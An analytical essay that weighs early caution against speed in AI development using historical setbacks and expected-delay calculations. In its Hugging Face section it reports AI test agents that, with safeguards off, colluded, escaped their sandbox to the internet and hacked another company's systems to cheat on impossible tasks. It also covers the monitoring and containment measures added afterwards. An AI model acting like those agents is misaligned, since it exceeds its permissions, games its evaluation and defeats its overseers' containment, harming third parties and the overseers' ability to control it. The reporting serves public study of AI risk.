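| Jesse Gelsinger's death, 1999 | One university's trials | About 7 years for new trials | 1–5 years | Unsafe delivery methods, later leukaemia cases |
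| Challenger, 1986 | 32 months | About 6 years for flights, nearly | 3–7 years for waiting spacecraft | Optimistic schedules |
| Columbia, 2003 | 29 months, then another year | About 6 years for flights | Up to 4 years for the space station | A tight schedule |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 20 months in the United States | Deliveries still below 2018 level in 2024 | About 2 years for Boeing, near zero for passengers | The pandemic |

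### Why some setbacks last longer

The Shuttle and the 737 MAX returned to flight after engineers found and fixed a specific fault. Regulators could say what had to change and check that it had. Nuclear engineers also learned what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and they made reactors safer. But many people objected to nuclear power itself rather than to a specific fault, and repairing one reactor design doesn't do much to answer that objection. Csereklyei cites research by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people saw nuclear power's risks as uncontrollable, catastrophic and a threat to future generations.

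After an AI accident, a convincing fix could be hard to find. If Westover is right that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, regulators who halt such models after an accident will have no obvious test for allowing them again. The fix would be easier if an ordinary security flaw had caused the accident.

When a technology has substitutes, an accident can set it back for longer, but the people who use it may wait less. Passenger airships never came back after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, but aeroplanes began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939, so travellers who wanted to fly waited about two years. Utilities could burn coal and gas instead of building reactors, which reduced the pressure to start building them again. Patients with an incurable disease have no substitute for a cure, so they would lose more from a delay than the travellers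 did, but they would also have a strong reason to demand that the research resume.

The length of a setback also depends on how many suppliers and countries are developing the technology. When NASA grounded the Shuttle, no other vehicle could do some of its work. Nuclear power had many builders, and Japan and South Korea kept building after Chernobyl while much of Europe stopped. AI development is similarly spread out, which should shorten a worldwide setback unless governments agree on a global halt.

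Demand before an accident may affect the length of the setback as much as anything that happens afterwards. Airlines had already ordered thousands of 737 MAX aircraft before the crashes, whereas American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1979. Csereklyei also found that countries that had built reactors recently were more likely to build more. A halt can therefore prolong itself, as trained workers leave and suppliers close.

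Demand can also end a setback. Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte (2026) reported in *More countries are turning to nuclear power* that nuclear power was reviving 40 years after Chernobyl and that war in the Middle East had given the revival a big boost. Demand for AI is strong now, which suggests a setback would be short, but an accident could coincide with a collapse in investment, and people would then probably blame the accident for the delay from both.

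### Accidents that people forget

The accidents in the table are a biased sample because all of them are famous, and most are famous partly because of what followed. Csereklyei names eight nuclear accidents at level five or above on the international scale, which runs to seven. Besides Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, they include the accident at Lucens and two accidents in 1957, a fire at Windscale in England and an explosion at a Soviet waste store. The Soviet explosion rated higher on the scale than Three Mile Island, but it happened at a secret military site and received very little coverage. Reactor construction worldwide went up after Lucens.

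Suppose the three famous accidents each caused an eight-year setback and the other five caused none. The average setback is then eight years for the famous accidents and three years for all eight. Either average can be used for L, provided that the accident probability refers to the same group of accidents. If a major accident has a 40 percent chance of happening, the expected delay is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 years. If only three in eight such accidents cause a setback, the chance of one that does is 15 percent, and the expected delay is again 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 years. Multiplying 40 percent by eight years would mix the two groups and give 3.2 years, which is far too long.

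Since p here covers only accidents that cause a setback, L should be estimated from those accidents too. It is easy to base p and L on different sets of accidents, because forecasts usually cover any major accident, while the accidents that come to mind are the ones that caused a backlash.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Some setbacks outlast the studies of them, and treating them as over when the data ends makes them look shorter than they are. Csereklyei could not measure an effect longer than 23 years for Chernobyl because her data ended in 2009, and Japan's recovery from Fukushima is still incomplete.

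### A range for the setback length

When engineers could find and fix the fault and customers still wanted the technology, the setback was usually between one and four years. After Chernobyl it was perhaps four to 13 years in the countries where construction slowed, though some of that delay had other causes. The worldwide effect was smaller because other countries kept building. If an AI accident provokes a backlash, a defensible range for the worldwide setback is about one to ten years. The lower half of that range seems more likely if a fix is available and other countries keep developing AI, and the upper half if nobody can show that the problem is solved. Setbacks of several decades are possible, and an average has to include them even if they are rare.

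In the running example, the break-even setback is five years, which is in the middle of this range, so we can't tell from history which path is better. History is more useful when the break-even setback is near or beyond one end of the range. If half a year of caution lowered the accident probability by 0.5, the break-even setback would be one year, and caution would have the shorter expected delay almost anywhere in the range. If two years of caution lowered the probability by only 0.1, the break-even setback would be 20 years, and only a setback as long as the worst national cases would justify the delay.

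## What AI accidents have led to so far

AI has already caused deaths, and AI accidents give more direct evidence about a backlash than accidents involving reactors or airliners. Driverless cars have the longest record. Several companies were building much the same product, so the damage to one company can be separated from the delay to all of them.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel was looking at her phone.

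Uber immediately stopped all its road tests, and a week later Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state. It returned to public roads that December, nine months after the crash. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving business to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The sale valued the business at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion in 2019. Uber sold partly because of the crash, but also because the business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and the pandemic had cut demand for Uber's ordinary rides.

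The crash affected the rest of the industry much less. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests. A bill that would have let companies put many more driverless cars on American roads died in the Senate at the end of 2018, but some senators had already objected to it on safety grounds before the crash. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, still opened a paid taxi service in Phoenix nine months after Herzberg's death, and in October 2020 it began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel. Most companies missed their targets in those years, mainly because driving turned out to be harder to automate than they expected.

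Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its taxi business after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. She survived. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials believed the company had hidden the dragging from them. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road in every city. It later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi project, citing the cost and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

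Much of that competition came from Waymo, which kept its California permits. In May 2023, before the Cruise accident, Waymo was providing about 10,000 rides a week and aimed to reach 100,000 by the following summer. It did so in August 2024, roughly on schedule, so the accident does not seem to have slowed Waymo.

Passengers still lost the rides that Cruise would have provided. If Cruise, which had a similar number of cars in San Francisco, had grown as fast as Waymo, the two companies would have provided 200,000 rides a week by August 2024. Waymo reached that number on its own in February 2025, so by this estimate the accident delayed the service by about six months. The delay may have been shorter, because Waymo probably won some of Cruise's customers. It was longer in some cities, such as Houston, where Cruise was just starting when it stopped and Waymo did not open until 2026.

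In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating and raised $16 billion the following month.

The number of deaths is a poor guide to the reaction. By 2024, US regulators had linked Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, to at least 13 fatal crashes. Under pressure from the regulators, Tesla recalled two million cars, but the recall was a software update and the cars stayed on the road. People could blame the drivers, who are responsible for their cars even on Autopilot. In Cruise's accident there was no driver to blame, and the company made matters worse by misleading the regulators.

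### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known accident with more general AI happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate with each other and get online, then broke into parts of OpenAI's network and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

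OpenAI allowed two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on their test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some recognised that the attack was unethical and joined anyway, while a few refused.

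The attack did little damage. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal.

OpenAI took more than a week to notice the incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. OpenAI linked the two events the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July. One of its teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May.

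OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company was already monitoring much of its other work in a similar way, but not these tests. Preventing this accident might therefore have required very little delay.

### Which stops did the accident cause?

Immediately after the discovery, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

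The attack was one of two causes that OpenAI gave. The other was Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had already reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI would probably have needed some of that time even if the agents had not attacked Hugging Face.

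The next pause followed a smaller accident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

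OpenAI also delayed the release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems told the Associated Press the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Agents that kept attempting impossible tasks had driven the July attack, so the accident may have made the company stricter about this fault.

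Some stops in 2026 had nothing to do with these accidents. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to control which models companies can release.

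| Announced or began (2026) | What stopped | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days | Government export controls |
| 7 August | Some work on OpenAI's Astra | Varied | The model's hacking ability |
| 18 August | Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | 2 weeks | The July attack and Astra's ability |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A second, smaller accident |
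| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when announced | The model's behaviour |
| November | Start of Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | Precaution, with no incident |

Counting every stop in the table as a reaction to accidents would make the delay from AI accidents look several times as long as it was. Only the September pause and part of the August pause clearly belong in the setback length.

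### What the reaction cost

The August and September pauses add up to 25 days, or about 0.07 years. This total leaves out some lost work. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that OpenAI would start a new training run instead of resuming the one in which the September accident happened. But some work continued during the pauses, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

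The safeguards that OpenAI added may delay its work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a company with a fixed amount of computing power had to monitor all of its work, it could do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83 percent, as much, and would lose about two months' work a year. That is an upper limit, because some work needs no monitoring and a sixth less computing power usually slows research by less than a sixth.

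Other safeguards are less burdensome once they are in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes entirely offline training and safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before its release. A central control room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, whether or not the researchers' own programs have an off switch. Moving research into this environment was expensive, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" as early as August, but it did not estimate the delays in weeks.

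Customers waited only briefly for Astra. OpenAI published its safety assessment of the model, *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the first pause, and the model was on sale by 11 September. Two months after its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had more demand than it could meet. It temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra's popularity had left it short of computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

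### When an accident makes everyone more careful

The attack also changed what AI executives wanted. It was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for supporting pacing. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff at a meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. By the end of September, Altman had publicly joined the calls for a slowdown. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it.

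If these calls succeed, the accident will have delayed AI development by far more than 25 days. For example, if the whole field responds by taking an extra year for safety, the delay is about a year, even though no single company stops for that long.

This kind of setback does not strengthen the case for caution from the start, at least when the aim is to get the benefits sooner. In the running example, caution adds one year and lowers the accident probability from 0.3 to 0.1. If an accident only makes developers take the year of care they had skipped, the setback length is one year. The expected delay is then 0.3 years on the fast path and 1.1 years on the cautious path. Going fast and slowing down after the first accident gives the shorter average delay because there is a 70% chance that no accident happens and developers never need the year of care.

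There are still good reasons to prefer early caution. The first accident might kill people, and the extra year might come too late to prevent a second. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack called it a major warning that "might be the last one we get".

### Governments and courts

Regulators and judges could impose longer stops than the companies chose. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) described the European Commission's questions about how the two companies contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. These inquiries are a direct reaction to accidents, since both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

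Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the law does not cover tests like these because it exempts research. A restriction would probably delay the benefits of AI more in Europe than elsewhere.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives were giving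 such warnings years before the attack, so the suit is weaker evidence of a reaction to the attack than the European inquiries are.

If the nonprofits won, the halt could be far longer than any pause so far. If the suit has a 2 percent chance of causing a three-year halt, to use invented numbers, it adds 0.06 years to the expected delay, about as much as the two pauses that OpenAI has already completed. It would be a mistake to leave the suit out because it will probably fail, or to count the halt it asks for as if it were certain.

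### Would a deadly accident be different?

Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. It had found a specific fault in its defences that it could fix. After a deadly accident, a government or court might make that decision, and would probably want proof that the technology was safe. Uber took nine months to return to the road after one death, and Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service.

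The number of deaths and the amount of damage are also poor guides to how strong the response to a larger accident would be. OpenAI's second accident was much less serious than its first, but the pause that followed lasted almost as long and covered more of its work. The company may have been quicker to stop because it had just been through a worse accident. If the public reacts in the same way, a string of small accidents could make the response to the next one much stronger.

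*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the forum post that compared AI with nuclear power, argues that the reaction to a disaster depends on whether people have someone to blame. It responds to the view that governments would do little about an AI disaster because they did so little to prevent another pandemic after COVID. The post argues that a virus that spreads naturally leaves people only dull institutional failures to be angry about. It predicts that if an AI company caused deaths on the scale of COVID, politicians would compete to condemn it, the company would close its AI research, and Congress would create a regulator like the FDA.

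The driverless car cases partly support this. Cruise's accident ended a $10 billion project, although it injured one woman, whom a human driver had hit first. People could also blame a company for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days of the first announcement. The public reaction was still too weak to stop the launch of Astra, so having a company to blame is evidently not enough when nobody has been hurt.

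Readers of the post raised other doubts. One agreed that a large disaster would bring strong rules but thought a small one would not, and that small accidents were more likely. Another imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city and experts disagreeing about whether an AI had hacked it. In this scenario, the evidence a year later points to an AI, but nobody knows which one, and the public has moved on. A third pointed out that banning only what had caused one big accident would not slow the rest of AI research much.

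Competition could also keep a halt short. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause hurt it competitively, and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. A company in that position will want to resume quickly, and a government that fears losing to China may also want it to resume.

Companies could still stop developing AI after investing heavily in it, although people often argue that they have invested too much to stop. Money already spent is gone whether a company continues or not, so it gives no reason to continue. GM, for example, abandoned Cruise after spending $10 billion. Investors keep funding a technology because they expect future profits. An accident that left those expectations intact would probably cause a short halt, while one that frightened off customers or exposed companies to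 huge damages could cause a long one.

The more important difference may be whether the public blames one company or all of them. Waymo kept growing after Cruise's accident because it had a different safety record and had not misled regulators. AI companies will find it harder to set themselves apart. After the July attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases where its models had escaped and reached real systems. According to 北京商报, the company moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability and paused nonessential training. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

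These cases suggest that an accident that kills people would set the field back by less than a year if only one company seems to be at fault, though that company could lose years or close. The estimate of one to ten years from other technologies fits an accident that discredits the whole field. No AI accident has done that yet, but a deadly attack by agents like those that every leading company is building could.

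### Backlash without an accident

Public opinion had turned against AI well before the attack on Hugging Face. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The increase came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no major accident explains it. The share was still 50 percent in June 2025, when only 10 percent felt more excited than concerned.

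Most Americans also say they would accept a slower pace. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible. But AI was advancing very quickly at the time. Worry delays a technology only when it changes what lawmakers, customers or investors do.

Many worries about AI have nothing to do with accidents. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent were concerned about its electricity use. Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won several demands, including limits on the use of AI in scripts.

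Opposition to data centres has had a more direct effect on AI development, because local officials can refuse permission to build them. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Developers can often build somewhere else, so these sums do not measure lost computing power. But the disputes show that a backlash can slow AI without an accident.

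If such a backlash would happen on either path, it delays both by the same number of years and does not affect the choice between them. But it makes the delay from an accident easy to overestimate. Suppose protests are already slowing AI by 20 percent, and after an accident progress runs 50 percent below normal for four years. Progress falls two years behind, but the protests would have caused 0.8 years of that delay anyway, so the accident caused 1.2 years. The delay from Three Mile Island is easy to overestimate for the same reason, because American reactor orders had collapsed before the accident.

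The pace of AI could also affect how strong this backlash is. If AI replaces workers over ten years instead of three, more of them can retire or retrain, and fewer may turn against it. Suppose that in the running example a year of caution also lowers the chance of a backlash over jobs from 0.4 to 0.3, and that this backlash would set AI back by three years. Caution then reduces the expected delay from backlash by 0.3 years, so the break-even setback for accidents falls from five years to (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 years. But a slower pace also gives opponents more time to organise before most people have seen any benefit from AI. If caution instead raised the chance of a backlash from 0.4 to 0.5, the break-even setback would rise from five years to 6.5.

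## Combining uncertain estimates, in years and in lives

The examples so far gave each input a single value. Nobody knows the inputs that well, so a real comparison has to start from several possible values and the chance of each.

Suppose caution costs one year (d = 1) and lowers the accident probability by 0.25, so the break-even setback is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 years. If an accident happens, there is a 70 percent chance that it sets AI back by one year, a 20 percent chance of five years and a 10 percent chance of 30 years. (These numbers are invented.)

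The *mean* setback, weighted by probability, is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.7 years. Caution then saves 0.25 × 4.7, or about 1.18 years, and adds one year of delay, so it is the better choice. The *median* setback, the middle one when setbacks are ordered by length and weighted by probability, is only one year. Using the median, caution saves a quarter of a year and still adds a year of delay, so speed looks much better.

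### Why rare, long setbacks decide the result

Splitting the average into its parts shows where the advantage of caution comes from.

| Setback length (years) | Chance | Years caution saves, minus the year it costs | Contribution to the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | −0.75 | −0.525 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 10% | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| All | 100% | | 0.175 |

Without the 30-year setbacks, caution would clearly cause more delay than it prevents. They make up only a tenth of cases but account for three of the 4.7 years in the mean setback.

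As before, the mean is the right figure when the aim is to save lives. The median is closer to showing how things will probably turn out. If caution prevents some accidents and changes nothing else, there is a 75 percent chance that it prevents nothing and delays the benefits by a year. There is a 17.5 percent chance that it prevents a one-year setback, which leaves no net delay, and a 7.5 percent chance that it brings the benefits sooner. So someone can correctly predict that caution will probably delay AI and still be wrong to choose speed.

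This makes the answer depend on the number with the least evidence. Faster development would come out ahead if the chance of a 30-year setback were below 7.5 percent, with the other two in the same proportion as before, or if the longest setback lasted less than 23 years. There is little historical evidence for a worldwide setback of 30 years, apart from the rough figures for Chernobyl from Makarin and colleagues. But leaving out long setbacks because they are hard to estimate would amount to estimating their chance at zero.

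### Inputs that depend on each other

The risk reduction, Δp, is uncertain too. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, which averages 0.25. If it is independent of the setback length, we can multiply the two averages and get the same 1.18 years. The break-even setback is still four years. Averaging the separate break-even setbacks, 10 years and 2.5 years, would wrongly give 6.25 years.

Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated. Suppose the safety problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, caution lowers the accident probability by 0.4, and the setback from an accident is always one year because engineers can quickly fix the cause. If it is hard, caution lowers the probability by only 0.1, and the setback has a 40 percent chance of lasting one year, a 40 percent chance of lasting five years and a 20 percent chance of lasting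 30 years, for a mean of 8.4 years.

Across both cases, each setback length is as likely as before, and Δp still averages 0.25. But caution now saves only 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 8.4 = 0.62 years, so moving fast leads to less expected delay. This is because the long setbacks mostly happen in the case where caution does little to prevent them. The same could well be true of AI if, as Westover argued, nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerous model is safe.

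The accident probabilities on the two paths are also connected. Suppose forecasts range from 0.1 to 0.5 for the fast path and from 0.05 to 0.25 for the cautious path. If the forecasters disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, and all think caution would halve the risk, Δp ranges from 0.05 to 0.25. Subtracting opposite ends of the two ranges would instead give −0.15 to 0.45, because it mixes different forecasters' numbers. Asking each forecaster for both probabilities and subtracting those avoids this problem.

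### Discounting later benefits

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later, a practice known as *discounting*. If AI's benefits are worth the same amount every year once they arrive, and the discount rate is r, a delay of t years loses this share of their total value:

share of value lost = 1 − e^(−r × t)

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a one-year delay loses 3.0 percent of the value and a 30-year delay loses 59 percent, so the longer delay is only 20 times as bad instead of 30. Discounting reduces the weight of long setbacks the most, and avoiding them is the reason for caution in this example.

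| | At 1.5% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost to a 1-year setback | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Value lost to a 5-year setback | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Value lost to a 30-year setback | 36.2% | 59.3% |
| Average loss if an accident happens | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| Loss that caution prevents (a quarter of the average) | 1.53% | 2.70% |
| Loss that caution causes | 1.49% | 2.96% |

At 3 percent, speed wins narrowly. At 1.5 percent, caution wins even more narrowly. The two paths tie at about 1.8 percent.

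The right discount rate depends on the kind of benefit. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for judging public projects, sets a general rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years. Most of that reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future and so gain less from an extra pound. The rate for health and life is 1.5 percent, because a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Under these rules, speed would be better in the example if AI's main benefit were higher incomes, but caution would be better if it were cures.

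The guidance may soon change. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a discount rate of 3 percent for almost everything, including health. The report would first convert health into money, and it suggests that the monetary value of health might reasonably grow by about 2 percent a year. The effective discount rate on health would then be about 1 percent a year, which favours caution. Applying 3 percent directly to a count of lives would leave out this growth and wrongly seem to favour speed.

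Freeman and Groom also proposed 1.5 percent for projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, because help is worth most when people are worst off. Preventing AI accidents might qualify. However, the gain counted here is that AI's benefits arrive earlier, and they need not arrive when people are badly off.

In Bostrom's model of extinction risk, discounting often favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries of extra life that advanced AI might bring.

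### When the benefits might never come

After Chernobyl, a 1987 referendum in Italy led the country to phase out its nuclear power and ban new plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The ban had no end date. If there is any chance that a backlash against AI will last forever, the mean setback is infinite, because even a tiny probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. By the inequality, any amount of caution would then be worthwhile if it lowered the accident probability at all, which can't be right.

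Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare how long patients survive, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommended averaging survival only up to a fixed date. With a ten-year limit, for example, a patient who lives longer is counted as surviving ten years. They said researchers must state their chosen limit and can also try others.

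The same method works for setbacks. Suppose a fifth of the 30-year setbacks in the example are permanent, which gives an 8 percent chance of a 30-year setback and a 2 percent chance of a permanent one. If we count at most 50 years of delay, the mean is 0.7 + 1 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 50 = 5.1 years, and caution saves 1.28 years. With a limit of 100 years, it saves 1.53. With a limit of 20 years, the mean falls to 3.7 and caution saves only 0.93 years, so speed leads to less expected delay. The two approaches tie when the limit is about 23 years.

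The limit can depend on whose interests we are considering. Someone who expects to live for 20 years after AI's benefits were due loses the same amount whether a setback lasts 20 years or forever. On these numbers, that person should prefer speed, while a child with 80 years ahead should prefer caution. Bostrom also concluded that old and sick people should generally want advanced AI sooner than young and healthy people should.

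The other solution is to use the share of value lost, which can't exceed 100 percent. With the same 2 percent chance of permanent abandonment and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, caution prevents a loss of 1.85 percent and causes a loss of 1.49 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it prevents 2.90 percent and causes 2.96 percent, so speed is still slightly better. Caution would be better at that rate too if the chance of permanent abandonment were above about 2.5 percent.

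The mean can be infinite even if every setback eventually ends. Suppose the chance that a setback lasts longer than x years is 1 ÷ x, for any x above one. Half of setbacks then last more than two years, and a hundredth last more than a hundred. Each time the length doubles, the chance halves, so every doubling adds the same amount to the mean, and the total never stops growing. With a limit of H years, the mean is 1 + ln H, which is 4.4 years for a limit of 30 and 5.6 for a limit of 100.

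*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by the economist Martin Weitzman and others, who found that standard calculations break down when people are deeply uncertain about catastrophic outcomes, and that this justifies strong precautions. Their conclusion is harder to apply to delays, because a precaution can itself cause a very long delay.

### The same test for overruns

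If we count unlikely, very long delays on the fast path, we have to count overruns on the cautious path too.

In the original example, caution avoids 1.175 years of delay and adds one year, which leaves a margin of 0.175 years. A 3.5 percent chance of a five-year overrun would erase that margin, as would a 0.6 percent chance of a 30-year overrun.

If both paths could lead to permanent abandonment, both expected delays are infinite, and we can't compare them until we cap the length of a delay. With a 50-year cap and a 2 percent chance that an accident's setback is permanent, caution avoids 1.275 years of expected delay. The planned slowdown takes one year, which leaves a net saving of 0.275 years. If that slowdown never ended, it would add another 49 years. Speed therefore gives the shorter expected delay if the chance of a permanent slowdown is above 0.275 ÷ 49, or about 0.6 percent.

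The chance that caution will prevent a permanent backlash is 0.25 × 0.02, or half a percent. A slowdown with a half percent chance of becoming permanent would therefore create as much risk of losing AI's benefits forever as it removed. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, so it may be more useful to ask how a particular slowdown would end, and whether it would expire unless officials renewed it.

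### From years to lives

Bostrom wrote that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. In an updated version of *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) gave 63 million for 2025 and expected the number to keep rising as the world's population ages. A year of caution would not necessarily kill 63 million people, so multiplying this number by the years of delay is not a reliable way to estimate the deaths caution would cause.

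But we should count only the deaths that AI would have prevented. Most people who die during a year's delay would have died anyway, because a cure would not have been ready or would not have reached them. According to *Public health round-up* (2026), noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia caused 74 percent of deaths in 2023. That is about 47 million deaths a year, a rough upper limit if new treatments for these diseases are the main benefit. AI might also help with infections, but it won't cure every chronic disease.

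Even an excellent treatment can take decades to prevent most of the deaths it could. Since 2015, doctors have been able to cure about 95 percent of hepatitis C patients with a 12-week course of pills. WHO's *Efforts to eliminate hepatitis delivers gains but more action needed* (2026) reported that only 20 percent of people with the disease have had treatment since then, and that deaths have fallen by 12 percent. Many people don't know they are infected, and many health systems are too weak to treat them. Discovering drugs faster would not solve either problem.

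HIV treatment has spread further, but it also took a long time. Effective drug combinations became available in 1996, yet deaths did not peak until 2004, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026). In 2010, 7.6 million of the 32.5 million people with HIV were receiving treatment. By 2025, 32.1 million of 41 million were, and deaths had fallen by 57 percent since 2010.

Progress against the diseases that kill the most people has come from many smaller improvements. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* found that the age-adjusted death rate from the main form of heart disease fell by 38 percent between 1990 and 2023, and the rate from stroke fell by 52 percent. Both prevention and treatment contributed to these declines. AI may speed up this progress, but the share of deaths it prevents will probably still start near zero and rise over many years.

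Suppose the share rises by one percentage point a year for 20 years and then stays at 20 percent, with 63 million deaths a year throughout. Delaying all of this by one year leads to about six million extra deaths in the first ten years. The total eventually reaches 0.2 × 63 million = 12.6 million, a fifth of the number we get by counting all deaths. In general, a delay costs

extra deaths = years of delay × deaths per year × share that AI eventually prevents

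Someone who expects AI to end ageing and nearly all disease could defend using almost all 63 million. Even then, the extra deaths would be spread over the decades in which the treatments reached people.

Preventing a death postpones it. A child cured of leukaemia may gain 70 years, while a 90-year-old cured of heart disease may gain three. Counting years of life captures this difference. In their estimate for Chernobyl, Makarin and colleagues counted the years of life that cleaner air would have saved, but they could not quantify the meltdowns that more reactors might have caused.

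### When the share of deaths cancels out

In the worked example, caution brings the benefits of AI 0.175 years sooner on average. That saves about 2.2 million lives if AI would eventually prevent 20 percent of deaths, and about 550,000 if it would prevent 5 percent. The share of deaths prevented affects only the size of caution's advantage.

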